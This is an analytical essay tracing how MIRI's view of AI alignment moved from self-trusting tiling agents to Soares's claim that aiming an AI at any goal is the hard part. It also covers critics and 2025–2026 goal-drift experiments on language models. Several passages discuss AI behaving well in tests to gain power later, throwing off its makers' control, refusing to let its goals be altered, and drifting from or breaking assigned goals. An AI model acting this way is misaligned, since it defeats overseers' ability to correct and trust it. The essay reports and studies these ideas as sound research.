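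One possible remedy is to subtract a penalty for the robot's impact on the world. Yudkowsky first supposed that the robot measures impact by counting how many things its action disturbs. That works until the robot learns that, because of gravity, every movement of its arm pulls slightly on the moon and everything else within gravity's reach. All actions then carry the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects the robot's choices. As with the diamond maximizer, a definition that worked in the AI's old model of physics fails in its improved one. A penalty based on how far things move has other faults. For example, a robot that cures a patient's cancer might make sure the patient dies anyway to keep the death statistics the same.

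Yudkowsky then turned to stable goals, illustrating the usual argument for goal preservation with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. The research problem was to describe an agent that makes the same kind of choice when it rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky presented this as a problem on which there had been progress, though the solutions were still complicated and inelegant. By contrast, he said that nobody could even express low impact properly, and he called the suspend button an open problem. In 2013, he had put stability ahead of getting the goal system right. The change in emphasis may reflect the results of the intervening years as much as a change of mind about which problem was harder to begin with.

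The language was also changing. In the abstract of *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a talk at New York University that October, Yudkowsky (2016) asked what could be hard about "pointing" a smarter-than-human agent at intended values or simple tasks. Using the same metaphor for both treats aiming an AI as one problem, whatever the target.

Soares developed this view in a talk at Google, whose transcript MIRI published in April 2017 as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He distinguished the values people intend an AI to have (V) from the goal it ends up with (U). He thought it was too early to worry about the wrong people building the first advanced AI, because well-intentioned people could not get good results from one either. He said researchers had "a very weak grasp" of how to align highly capable systems "with any particular goal".

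In support of this, he said that with an arbitrarily large computer he could write a program that powerfully changed the future in no particular direction, using something like Hutter's AIXI. He could not write one that put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, or one that maximized the amount of diamond in the universe. Unlimited computing power would remove most of the difficulty of making an AI capable, but not the difficulty of directing it. Of the documents from these years, this talk comes closest to what Soares wrote in 2023, and it predates the language models that gave the dispute its present importance. But he did not say in this comparison that aiming an AI at anything was *most* of the problem. He still expected that AI systems would need to learn human values, because those values are too complicated to write by hand.

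Soares also used a diagram with two arrows to show where work was needed. One arrow points at the objective, and the other at the objective's connection to the optimizer, the part of the system that searches for actions with high scores. If a team got the objective right but failed at the connection, the AI would contain a perfect description of what people want and pursue something else. The tiling agents could not fail in this way, because their goal was a formula in the rule that chose their actions. By 2017 Soares was treating the connection as a separate problem, although the diagram does not show which of the two he considered harder.

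## Did contemporaries accept that self-trust was a central problem?

Outside MIRI, most researchers who examined the tiling work closely did not accept that self-trust was a central problem. Some expected a capable AI to keep its goal without special help. Others agreed that keeping a goal might be hard but doubted that Löb's theorem was much of the reason.

### Is the obstacle only a problem for agents that use proofs?

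As soon as Yudkowsky posted the draft of the tiling paper in June 2013, readers objected that the obstacle came from modelling an AI as a theorem prover. One pointed out that evolution had produced people, who seem to get past such obstacles, and asked for a concrete example of a self-modification that would give an AI trouble.

Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on both AI and program verification, doubted that an AI could prove its changes to itself safe or would need to. He thought MIRI separated self-modification too sharply from everything else, since learning algorithms modify themselves all the time. He also expected researchers to solve most of MIRI's problems on the way to building any advanced AI, safe or not. But he held these views tentatively and thought it reasonable for MIRI to carry on.

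Readers argued about the calculator to work out where self-modification begins. One proposed that a calculator doesn't modify itself because it only moves between states that its designers fixed in advance. Another objected that a machine with fixed rules can simulate a machine that rewrites its rules. A third thought the label mattered less than whether an agent can examine how it will change and conclude that its decisions will improve. Such an agent could still use rules of thumb, but because it believed they worked, not merely because someone had built them in.

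One defender of the research imagined someone offering an agent $10 to kill itself. An agent that cannot conclude that its later decisions will be good has no reason to refuse. The defender agreed that real agents would probably not use logic so naively. Armstrong had shown that probabilities are not subject to Löb's theorem in the same way. But switching to them only weakens the proofs that self-trust is impossible, and someone still has to show that it is possible.

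Fallenstein answered the point about evolution by saying that natural selection had to make people good at planning and predicting themselves, but didn't have to make them extremely reliable at it. Yudkowsky likewise replied that people don't change themselves billions of times in succession, so they are no evidence that human-quality reasoning is good enough for that.

Readers then debated whether proofs are the only way to stay reliable for so long. Jonah Sinick noted that the risk need not be tiny at every step if it falls quickly. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent for the first change, 0.1 per cent for the second, 0.01 per cent for the third and so on, the total stays below 2 per cent for any number of changes. Another reader asked why the risk should fall like that.

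Steinhardt suggested using martingales, random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. Fallenstein worked out what this might mean. Give the AI a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it never recovers. Suppose it makes only changes that leave its expected score at least as high as before. Because the score can never exceed 1, we then have:

present score ≤ expected later score ≤ probability of no catastrophe

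An AI with a score of 0.95 would therefore have at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, however many changes it made. Fallenstein thought this restated the problem without solving it, since nobody knew what the score should measure or how to keep it from falling. Steinhardt replied that restating the problem helped in finding methods, such as letting an AI take a risk only when it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks. Yudkowsky asked where the basic guarantees would come from, since statistical tests guarantee nothing once the AI meets a new kind of situation.

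Steinhardt accepted that an AI must stay reliable through many changes but disputed the method. Sinick came closer to denying that keeping a goal is hard. He expected a self-improving AI's goals to become more stable by default, and compared it to the Chinese economy, which had long stagnated but now grew fairly dependably.

### Why not demand a proof of safety for every change?

Steinhardt and Fallenstein continued the argument later in 2013, in the comments on a forum post about the inefficiency of theoretical research. Fallenstein had not yet joined MIRI's staff. *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013) introduced her as a researcher at Bristol University who modelled human and animal behaviour and had attended two MIRI workshops.

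Steinhardt described a program that may replace the function that chooses its actions if it can verify that, from some point on, the new function will always earn more utility. No method can verify this for every possible replacement, but the program can restrict itself to replacements that are easy to check. For example, it could sort all states of the world into a finite number of groups and record every move between groups that might be possible. If no series of moves leads to the group "the bridge has collapsed", the bridge is safe. Engineers already use such techniques on fairly complex systems. Failing that, Steinhardt suggested, the program could require every change to come with a proof that it is safe.

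Steinhardt trusted his first program because it would accept only changes with a proof of safety. Fallenstein replied that this was "precisely the 'obvious' strategy that's the starting point for MIRI's work". To approve a successor that works the same way, the program would need the same argument, which is where it runs into the Löbian obstacle.

Steinhardt thought the program should do some "actual work" and check what its successor would do. Fallenstein answered that this is impossible over a long series of successors, because the first AI cannot analyse the millionth, which will use design principles that neither the first AI nor its makers understand. The first AI can only reason that the millionth will be safe because the one before it builds only safe AIs, and so on back to the start.

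Another participant asked about a robotic arm that bakes cakes in a box containing a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI may also rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The module could presumably approve a faster method of sorting lists, because it can check that the new method gives the same results as the old one. The AI could therefore improve everything except its own judgement about safety and still keep the puppy quite safe. But if the AI wants to replace the module with a better one, the old module has to approve decisions that it cannot foresee.

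To explain why an AI should rely on proofs at all, Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while preserving his values. If the emulation used careful human reasoning, she expected it either to end up with very different values or to realise that it could not be confident enough to continue. Formal proof was the only way she knew to reach the necessary confidence for most of the changes.

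Steinhardt's main complaint was that this argument was too abstract. He wanted concrete examples, and those he knew from AI and program verification counted against it. Fallenstein said that she could describe simple logical agents that ran into the obstacle, but not a realistic self-rewriting AI, because nobody could yet describe any realistic AI of that generality. They did identify where they disagreed. Steinhardt agreed that he expected some form of human-like reasoning to escape Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. So he too denied only that this research addressed the difficulty. Fallenstein made the stronger case on the narrower question of proofs, but her argument for needing them depended on the AI making billions of changes.

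### Could an AI solve the problem for itself?

Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on probabilistic self-reference, challenged that number. In his Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argued that a human-level AI could handle stable self-improvement itself.

Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve the self-trust problem on the way to human-level AI, and could otherwise safely leave it to the AI. He argued that an agent that shares our values and estimates quantities as well as we do can also estimate the value of building another agent. It will not predictably overestimate or underestimate that value, so it will build the other agent when that is a good idea. If great caution is needed, it will know that as well as we would.

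He also thought talk of billions of changes was misleading. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system nearly 14 times as efficient (1.3^10), and by then it can redesign itself far better than its makers could. Waiting to combine small changes into 30 per cent improvements would slow progress by less than 25 per cent, so the relevant number of changes is in the tens. If each change carries an independent 1 per cent risk of losing the goal, the goal has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten changes. Raising that to 99 per cent would require a risk per change of about one in a thousand, rather than one in a billion.

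Christiano thought ordinary methods could achieve much of this reliability, such as having old versions of a system monitor new ones. The most worrying bugs subtly change what a program optimises while leaving it behaving almost as intended. He considered these much easier to avoid than bugs in general.

Of these objections, Christiano's is the most direct denial that keeping a goal is especially hard, but he assumes that somebody has already built an AI that shares our values. In a discussion of the essay, he said he did not see a "super-hard problem" in designing a powerful successor that does what the original AI wants, especially for people who had already built one AI that did what they wanted. This leaves installing the goal in the first AI as the harder task.

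MIRI's researchers conceded much of this. In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (2014), Fallenstein accepted that Christiano's plan had a good chance of working if the first AI shared our values, reasoned as well as we do and had a clean design that its makers understood. Such an AI could improve itself ten or twenty times, with each version monitoring the next, and then work out how to make much longer series of changes safely. Fallenstein had not considered this argument before reading Christiano's essay.

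What remained in dispute was whether anyone could build the first AI and be justifiably confident of two things:

1. It is really trying to achieve the goals its makers programmed into it.
2. Its reasoning will still work on surprising problems that nobody has tested it on.

Fallenstein worried more about the AI's reasoning. She thought it fairly plausible that, if the design was clean enough, she could look at the part of the AI's memory labelled "goals" and see that the AI was optimising for what was stored there. But she could not watch a hundred AIs improve themselves to superintelligence and count how many went wrong. She thought people might be able to cope with strange situations because natural selection had favoured robustness, which an artificial mind would not necessarily have.

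According to her, Yudkowsky was mostly worried about whether the AI would be optimising for the right values. He initially thought that if an AI could prove fifty interesting theorems to the satisfaction of top mathematicians, it could probably turn itself into a superintelligence while keeping its original goals, "whether or not these are ours". She objected that proving theorems would not test how the AI copes when its model of the world changes, or when it stops treating itself as separate from the world. He then moved significantly towards her view. Christiano commented that he agreed with Yudkowsky about the main difficulty but was less convinced that stable self-modification had much to do with that difficulty.

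This exchange is some of the best evidence from the period that Yudkowsky already considered installing a goal harder than keeping one. Fallenstein warned that she might have misunderstood him, but by her account he expected a sufficiently able AI to keep its goals and feared that they would be the wrong ones. The comparison was between the AI's goals and its reasoning, so we can't tell from it whether he thought installing a goal was harder than choosing one.

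Yudkowsky still had a reason to study self-modification in advance. He told Christiano that the work would be pointless if an AI that already had the right preferences could become as capable as all the available mathematicians without improving itself along the way. But he thought AI systems would probably start improving themselves at a low level before they reached human ability, and so might become good at redesigning themselves before they could do it safely. Fallenstein found this plausible but suspected that a small protected layer that only people could change would be enough at that stage.

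### Would the research help with real systems?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had made risks from advanced AI a priority, tried to assess MIRI's research systematically. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the other was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on self-trust in a proof assistant. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. The fifth result, on logical induction, was still unpublished, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying how MIRI's agenda related to safety.

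The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared its total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

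Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000. It called its judgement of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative. Its reasons for giving anything at all included MIRI's early work explaining the problem of aligning an AI's values. The following year, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years.

The assessment is narrower evidence about self-trust than it looks, because only one of the five results dealt with the subject directly and the selection left out the 2013 tiling paper. Two of the four advisers had already published objections to the research, although Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviewers'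 reaction was a poor measure of progress. Their reaction is still decent evidence that well-informed researchers did not see self-trust as central, but none of these findings implies that keeping a goal is easy.

MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable, and Soares (2016) answered them one by one in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. An adviser doubted that a problem in the foundations of logic would matter to agents that rely on heuristics. Soares replied that if a heuristic approximates a method that doesn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. The 2013 coin example partly supports him, because its agent uses no proofs and still loses money by trusting the wrong component. But it doesn't show that studying logic is the best way to prevent such losses.

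The same adviser suggested giving agents enough extra axioms to trust their successors to some large finite depth, or letting them improve only certain modules. Soares said MIRI had tried a modular approach and found it did not help. He said the finite approach would treat a symptom that MIRI was studying to learn about the underlying gap in theories of reasoning. He thought most of the disagreement came from two other questions: how hard it is to align a very capable AI without understanding its reasoning in a principled way, and how much basic research can influence which kind of advanced AI comes first.

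In 2017, Dewey published his own analysis of all of MIRI's work on highly reliable agents, including Vingean reflection. He began by reconstructing the case for this work, which starts from the premises that advanced AI will have a huge impact and that people may be unable to intervene once it is powerful enough. On this view, designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. This argument does not depend on Löb's theorem or any particular failure. Dewey agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried if they had no description of an AI that made them confident in its alignment.

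But he doubted that MIRI's theories would provide one. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Even AIXI did not seem to have been applicable in practice. He also thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could make a terrible decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It would not need a perfect grasp of human values either, because with a roughly correct idea of them it would know to ask before doing anything drastic.

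Dewey put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20 per cent if researchers did little other alignment work, and about 10 per cent given the alternatives. He still wanted some of the research to continue, partly because so few others would do it. He also said AI researchers had shown much more interest in MIRI's other topics, value specification and corrigibility. So the parts of the agenda about giving an AI the right goal, and correcting the AI if its goal is wrong, had won more acceptance than the part about trusting successors.

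Soares replied that he did not expect an AI's code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought most serious flaws would stop the system from working or make it obviously misaligned. He worried more about early decisions that look small and are hard to undo. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

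### How MIRI's case for the work changed

MIRI's researchers had expected the fastest route to advanced AI to look different from their models. According to notes of a strategy discussion with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, that route was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, very different from a system designed for safety from the start. But in 2013 Fallenstein still thought a safe self-improving AI would probably use something very much like formal proofs for most of its changes to itself. After reading Christiano's essay, Fallenstein planned to study more kinds of self-improvement models while continuing some work on proofs.

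By 2016 Soares considered it almost certain that practical advanced AI would not be based on logic. He said MIRI used logic because mathematicians had no better tool for reasoning about what programs will do, and that MIRI would gladly adopt a better one. Logical induction was one result of the search for better tools.

In 2016 MIRI also began to divide its research between its two agendas, broadening its work without giving up on the theory of reliable agents. According to Open Philanthropy, it would spend a significant part of its time designing safe systems descended from current machine learning.

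In his 2017 reply to Dewey, Soares defended that theory without mentioning billions of rewrites. He thought it would be particularly hard to improvise, late in development, a way to ensure that an AI's cognitive work is "being directed at solving the right problems" and at solving them as its designers want. This concern is much closer to installing a goal than to keeping one. But he gave it as a reason to study all the topics under reliable agent design, and he did not claim that the tiling results had shown how to direct an AI's work.

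## What does the later aimability claim say, and what picture of AI does it assume?

In early 2023 Soares returned to the subject of directing an AI's cognitive work because some people had misunderstood his claim that most of the alignment problem is pointing powerful cognition at anything at all. His post, which MIRI republished in February, explains the claim but does not argue for it.

On the reading he rejected, any practical AI will have a tidy internal structure built around a single objective. That objective will sit in a "goal slot" and determine what the rest of the system works towards. The challenge is to put your own objective there before another ends up there by chance.

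Soares meant that the first minds people make would have no such slot. He expected a "spaghetti-code mess" of kludges, makeshift parts that work but don't fit together neatly, with no separate goal to unify them. Some parts would conflict, and the AI's eventual behaviour would depend on how it resolved these conflicts when it reflected on itself. Giving an AI even a rough goal slot that stays stable under reflection is therefore hard in itself. He thought it would take a mastery of cognition that researchers are very unlikely to reach unless they deliberately favour designs that people can understand and aim.

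Suppose that training has given a road builder three drives instead of a goal: it likes approval, flat surfaces and gravel. All three favour building roads during training, but the builder later notices that they can conflict. When two drives conflict, it keeps the one that the third supports and deletes the other. If the first conflict is about a meadow that the villagers don't want paved, approval opposes flatness. Gravel supports flatness, because paving uses gravel, so the builder deletes its drive for approval and stops caring about objections. But if it first notices that loose gravel makes a surface uneven, flatness opposes gravel. Approval supports flatness, because people praise smooth roads, so the builder deletes its drive for gravel and still cares what the villagers think. The same drives can therefore lead to different goals, depending on which conflict the builder notices first.

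Soares also holds two beliefs that he thought might have caused the confusion. One is that a full superintelligence will have resolved most of its internal tensions and will at least behave as if it had one goal. The other is that even a messy AI will usually look as if it is pursuing some objective if it can steer the future towards a narrow range of outcomes. But by the time a superintelligence has given itself a goal slot, it won't let anyone alter that slot. So the makers can fill a slot only if they manage to build one early.

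This is also why he was dissatisfied with many answers to the diamond-maximizer problem. People proposed training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts, but they didn't show what it would pursue once it had resolved the conflicts among its goals.

### How this differs from a tiling agent

The reading that Soares rejected nearly describes the agents in the 2013 paper. The AI he pictures differs from those agents on every point below.

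| | Tiling agent | Early AI as Soares describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal is | In a formula, G, inside the decision rule | Nowhere in particular; behaviour comes from many interacting parts |
| Who can read it | The designers, and any agent that inspects the program | Nobody, because there is no separate goal to read |
| What reflection does | Checks a proposed successor against G | Decides which drives survive, and so helps to create the goal |
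| What would solve the problem | A theory and a decision rule that let the agent trust a successor with the same goal | An understandable mind with something like a goal slot that stays stable under reflection |

The concern with stability under reflection carries over from the early work, but the danger is different. The tiling agent has a clear goal but cannot justify trusting its successor's proofs. The AI in Soares's post could reason perfectly and trust itself completely, and still end up with a goal its makers never intended.

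Unlike the earlier research, the aimability claim assumes an AI with no explicit goal to preserve. The Löbian obstacle concerns proofs about G, and the theorem of Everitt and colleagues uses the agent's first utility function to evaluate every later policy. Neither result applies to an agent that starts without such a formula or utility function. If somebody built a stable slot for a goal, the tiling results might help show that the goal in it would last, but most of the work Soares has in mind would already be done.

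Soares's picture also makes it harder to separate installing a goal from keeping it. The builder of a tiling agent can install G and then ask whether the agent's successors will keep it. If reflection helps determine what an AI pursues, nobody can inspect an early version and conclude that the goal is in place. Yudkowsky's four-part list from 2005 also treated acquiring and keeping a goal as one problem, but he imagined a system that could prove it followed a given invariant. Soares combines them because the early AI has no such invariant.

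### What training changes

For a tiling agent, installing a goal mostly means writing it down correctly, because the agent's rule then makes it pursue that goal. Modern developers instead train large networks, adjusting the numbers inside them until their behaviour scores well. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares contrasted this with an earlier period when AI researchers tried to develop a working theory of cognition. He wrote that they failed, and that most people in the field no longer try to understand the minds they build.

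Training makes a goal easier to express in one respect, because developers can supply examples or ratings where they couldn't write a formula. But it makes getting the AI to adopt that goal much harder, because training rewards behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might have come to prefer smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks from its owner or bright colours, and most likely it has a mixture of such preferences. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a much smarter AI.

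Soares expects trained minds to care about things that merely accompanied success in training, often in oddly specific ways. Natural selection favoured people who ate what helped them reproduce, but it produced people who like ice cream frozen but not melted. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimization* for cases where a trained model contains a learned optimizer, whose objective may differ from the one used in training.

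*How could you possibly choose what an AI wants?* argues that the hard part is making an AI "really deeply care" about some X, rather than choosing X. "Deeply" refers to reflection here too. On this account, a superintelligence will eventually throw off its makers' control and ask itself what it really wants, and its makers need it to find that it still wants to help.

Soares thinks a solution would roughly require studying a trained network until its tangled parts make sense, then rearranging them around a chosen goal. He warns that whoever learns to untangle the network will also learn to make it more capable, because a tangled mind is inefficient and sometimes works against itself. He guesses that the big gains in capability will come first. By late 2023 he was recommending that people stop building more powerful AI altogether and look for another route to a good future. In 2013 Yudkowsky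 had worried that crude methods of self-improvement would not preserve a goal, but he was still thinking about how a careful team might build a cleaner system.

### Reflection in the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its supplement use this picture to answer the hope that a sufficiently smart AI will understand what its makers wanted, and so might notice that its own goals are flawed and repair them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* that an AI will use its current preferences to decide what to prefer in future.

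They return to the comparison with evolution, which also failed to make us *want* to care most about spreading our genes. We would rather love a few children than spend our lives at a sperm or egg donor clinic. Similarly, an AI will have preferences about how to change itself, which may not match what its makers would have chosen.

An AI also has less reason to correct its goals than its beliefs. If it keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments, almost any goal gives it a reason to improve. But if it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will see that wanting them leads to more of them, which is a success by its own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a goal self-endorsing. They expect that an AI that keeps modifying itself will eventually settle into a *reflective equilibrium*, in which its core preferences hardly change.

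This is Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, applied to a mind that doesn't yet have one consistent goal. In the standard theory, learning that the shop has run out of orange juice changes how useful it is to go there, but not how much you like orange juice. Human values are less orderly. Someone who drives to a shop a hundred times may grow fond of the drive itself, and a person can come to care about strangers after reading a story. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to be messy in other ways that nobody has foreseen.

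*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that even desirable drives might not survive. Suppose training gives an AI something like curiosity, which for a planner is a rough substitute for calculating how valuable new information would be. An AI that can do the calculation directly, and has no fondness for being curious, may remove the drive as obsolete. The piece warns that an AI could undo its developers' progress "in an afternoon" this way. It acknowledges that present systems cannot reshape themselves like this, because they understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons.

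The argument gives a good reason not to rely on reflection to correct a badly installed goal, but it is weaker evidence that reflection would destroy a good one. A kind AI could endorse being kind, just as people endorse loving their families. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI's preferences about its own preferences are no more likely to be kind than its other preferences. But someone who thinks training produces fairly humane drives could expect it to produce fairly humane preferences about those drives too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what training installs before the AI begins to reflect.

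### Does a safe AI need exactly the right goal?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticized the book in an essay he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He finds it plausible that powerful AI systems trained with current methods will have strange, inhuman motives. He also accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence optimizing the long-term future for slightly wrong values would create a world with almost nothing of value. But he thinks we should aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power, and that we don't need one whose values are good enough to optimize the long-term future.

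Carlsmith thinks such an AI can tolerate more error because the motives that keep it safe apply to actions rather than to long-term outcomes. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty throughout training. The difference could matter enormously if each AI tried to fill the universe with its favourite thing, but the two may agree in every case that matters if each only checks whether a proposed action is acceptable. He compares this to image classifiers, which can recognize cats reliably enough for practical use even though odd images that wouldn't fool a person can fool them.

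He thinks the book moves too quickly from showing that an AI would behave strangely in some situations to concluding that it would try to take over. Even if one of an AI's many drives makes power attractive, other drives may outweigh it, especially if the AI has few opportunities to seize power and might fail. He also distinguishes training from evolution. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it, but language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training. People who treat a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier.

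If Carlsmith is right, an AI can be safe enough to use without a goal slot, as long as its tangle of drives leads it to reject dangerous actions in the situations it actually meets. His answer to the problem of reflection is largely to avoid relying on reflection. He calls the degree of generalization needed for an AI to act well through every future change in its psychology "intimidatingly large". He would rather increase an AI's abilities while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it again at its new level. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks this could happen but need not, particularly for the moderately capable systems he hopes will help with later alignment research.

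This approach does not entirely escape the tiling problem. An agent that refuses to lie may refuse now even if this leads it to tell five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimize the total number of lies. By the same logic, it might have no objection to building an assistant that lies. Carlsmith recognizes that a safe AI must not do this, and suggests instructing it not to create successors that won't follow its instructions. The 2015 corrigibility paper similarly requires an agent to build only successors that obey the shutdown button. An AI would still have to judge whether a smarter successor met such a condition.

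Carlsmith is also far from concluding that alignment is easy. An AI told to make money without breaking the law may look for harmful schemes that are technically legal, or decide that enough money justifies a crime. It might also behave well in tests so that it can gain power later. He calls relying on powerful AI systems with alien motives an "extremely scary situation" and wants people to try very hard to avoid it.

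### Do language models keep an assigned goal?

Researchers have begun to test whether language models stick to a goal over long tasks. In most of these experiments, the goal is in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. The system prompt is a little like a goal slot, since people can read and change it. But the dispositions a model has from its training determine what it does with the prompt.

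Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the model had to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund while emails and news articles pressed it to pursue profit. In another, it had to pursue profit while they pressed it to minimize emissions. The researchers compared the proportion of available money each model put into suitable shares with and without this pressure. A fall from 80 per cent without pressure to 60 per cent with it would give a goal drift score of 0.2.

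When the prompt only stated the goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A more forceful prompt greatly reduced the drift, so the drift depended partly on how clearly the researchers had expressed the goal.

In a harder test, Arike and colleagues told the models to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the shares it already held. The researchers found suggestive evidence that models drift because they copy the pattern of their own earlier actions.

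In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. The prompt still stated the original goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the investment tests. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, so the result depends on the task.

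The takeover test is closer to the worry about successors than the original test is. A tiling agent inherits its parent's formula, whereas some of these models inherited their predecessor's mistakes despite having the right instructions. Menon and colleagues found the opposite problem, models keeping a goal too well, when they edited a model's system prompt halfway through a run to give it a new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, so changing the prompt was not enough to install the new one.

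Values from training can also displace an assigned goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule was to save time by reusing an earlier security check, but the code contained comments in favour of checking again. GPT-5 mini broke this rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in every case. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted more readily towards privacy than away from it, but Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes gave up privacy for more useful data.

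If the goal is what the system prompt says, GPT-5 mini failed to keep it. But the model may have been acting on a preference for security that its developers had installed more firmly than obedience to this rule. According to some of the comments, following the rules would also cause security or legal problems, and a conscientious human programmer might have broken them too. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that training can install fairly persistent values and that a prompt instruction does not control everything a model does.

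The experiment most like self-modification let six models rewrite their own system prompts. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, ran it 54 times, starting from an empty prompt. Each model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and decided whether to adopt it or stop. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred among the values all six models wrote down, and these values stayed stable even in a run of 101 rewrites.

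The models were less reliable at judging whether a rewrite was an improvement. Stroganov had them compare answers produced with the old and new prompts, without telling them which was which. GPT-4o could not consistently tell the answers apart in any of 20 comparisons of its rewrites. For GPT-5.1, the old prompt gave the better answer in 8 of 18 comparisons and the new one in 3, although the model had approved every change.

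Stroganov measured which values the prompts contained, but not whether the models acted on them. The models also couldn't alter their weights, so they judged the hundredth rewrite with the same trained dispositions as the first. Soares is concerned about an AI that can revise its dispositions too.

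## Was the aimability emphasis a clarification or a new position?

In a 2023 post, Soares said that most of the alignment problem is pointing an AI at anything at all. There are three ways to explain how MIRI got there from its early papers. Its leaders may have believed this all along and later found better words for it. They may have always recognised two problems, writing a goal down and getting an AI to pursue it, and later decided that the second was bigger. Or they may have once assumed that an AI would pursue the goal it was given, and then changed their minds.

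| Explanation | What we should find in the early documents | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better wording | Statements, perhaps clumsy ones, that most of the difficulty is getting an AI to pursue even a simple goal | An early text that treats writing down human values as the main difficulty |
| Shift of weight | Both problems, with writing the goal down as a larger share of the difficulty than in 2023 | An early ranking that matches the one from 2023 |
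| New view | Only the problem of writing the goal down | An early text that treats pursuit as a separate, unsolved problem |

Only texts from the time can really test these predictions, but much of the argument since 2023 has been between people who quote those texts and people who wrote them and recall what they meant.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's leaders had recognised both problems and should admit that one of them, which MIRI called "value identification", had turned out easier than they expected. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Value identification problem*, defined it as the part of alignment that deals with "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and telling them apart from other outcomes. Barnett took a solution to be an explicit, usable function that rates any outcome roughly as an ordinary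 person would.

Such a function is more than an AI that understands human values. Suppose the road-building creature knows perfectly well that the villages matter. Its knowledge doesn't help the builder if it lies or keeps quiet. The builder would be much better off with an inspector in the workshop who gives an honest verdict on any plan. Barnett's argument is about the inspector:

1. MIRI's researchers said that a function of this kind would be hard to produce. Soares, for example, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".
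2. They also said that it would be hard to get an AI to care about maximizing the function.
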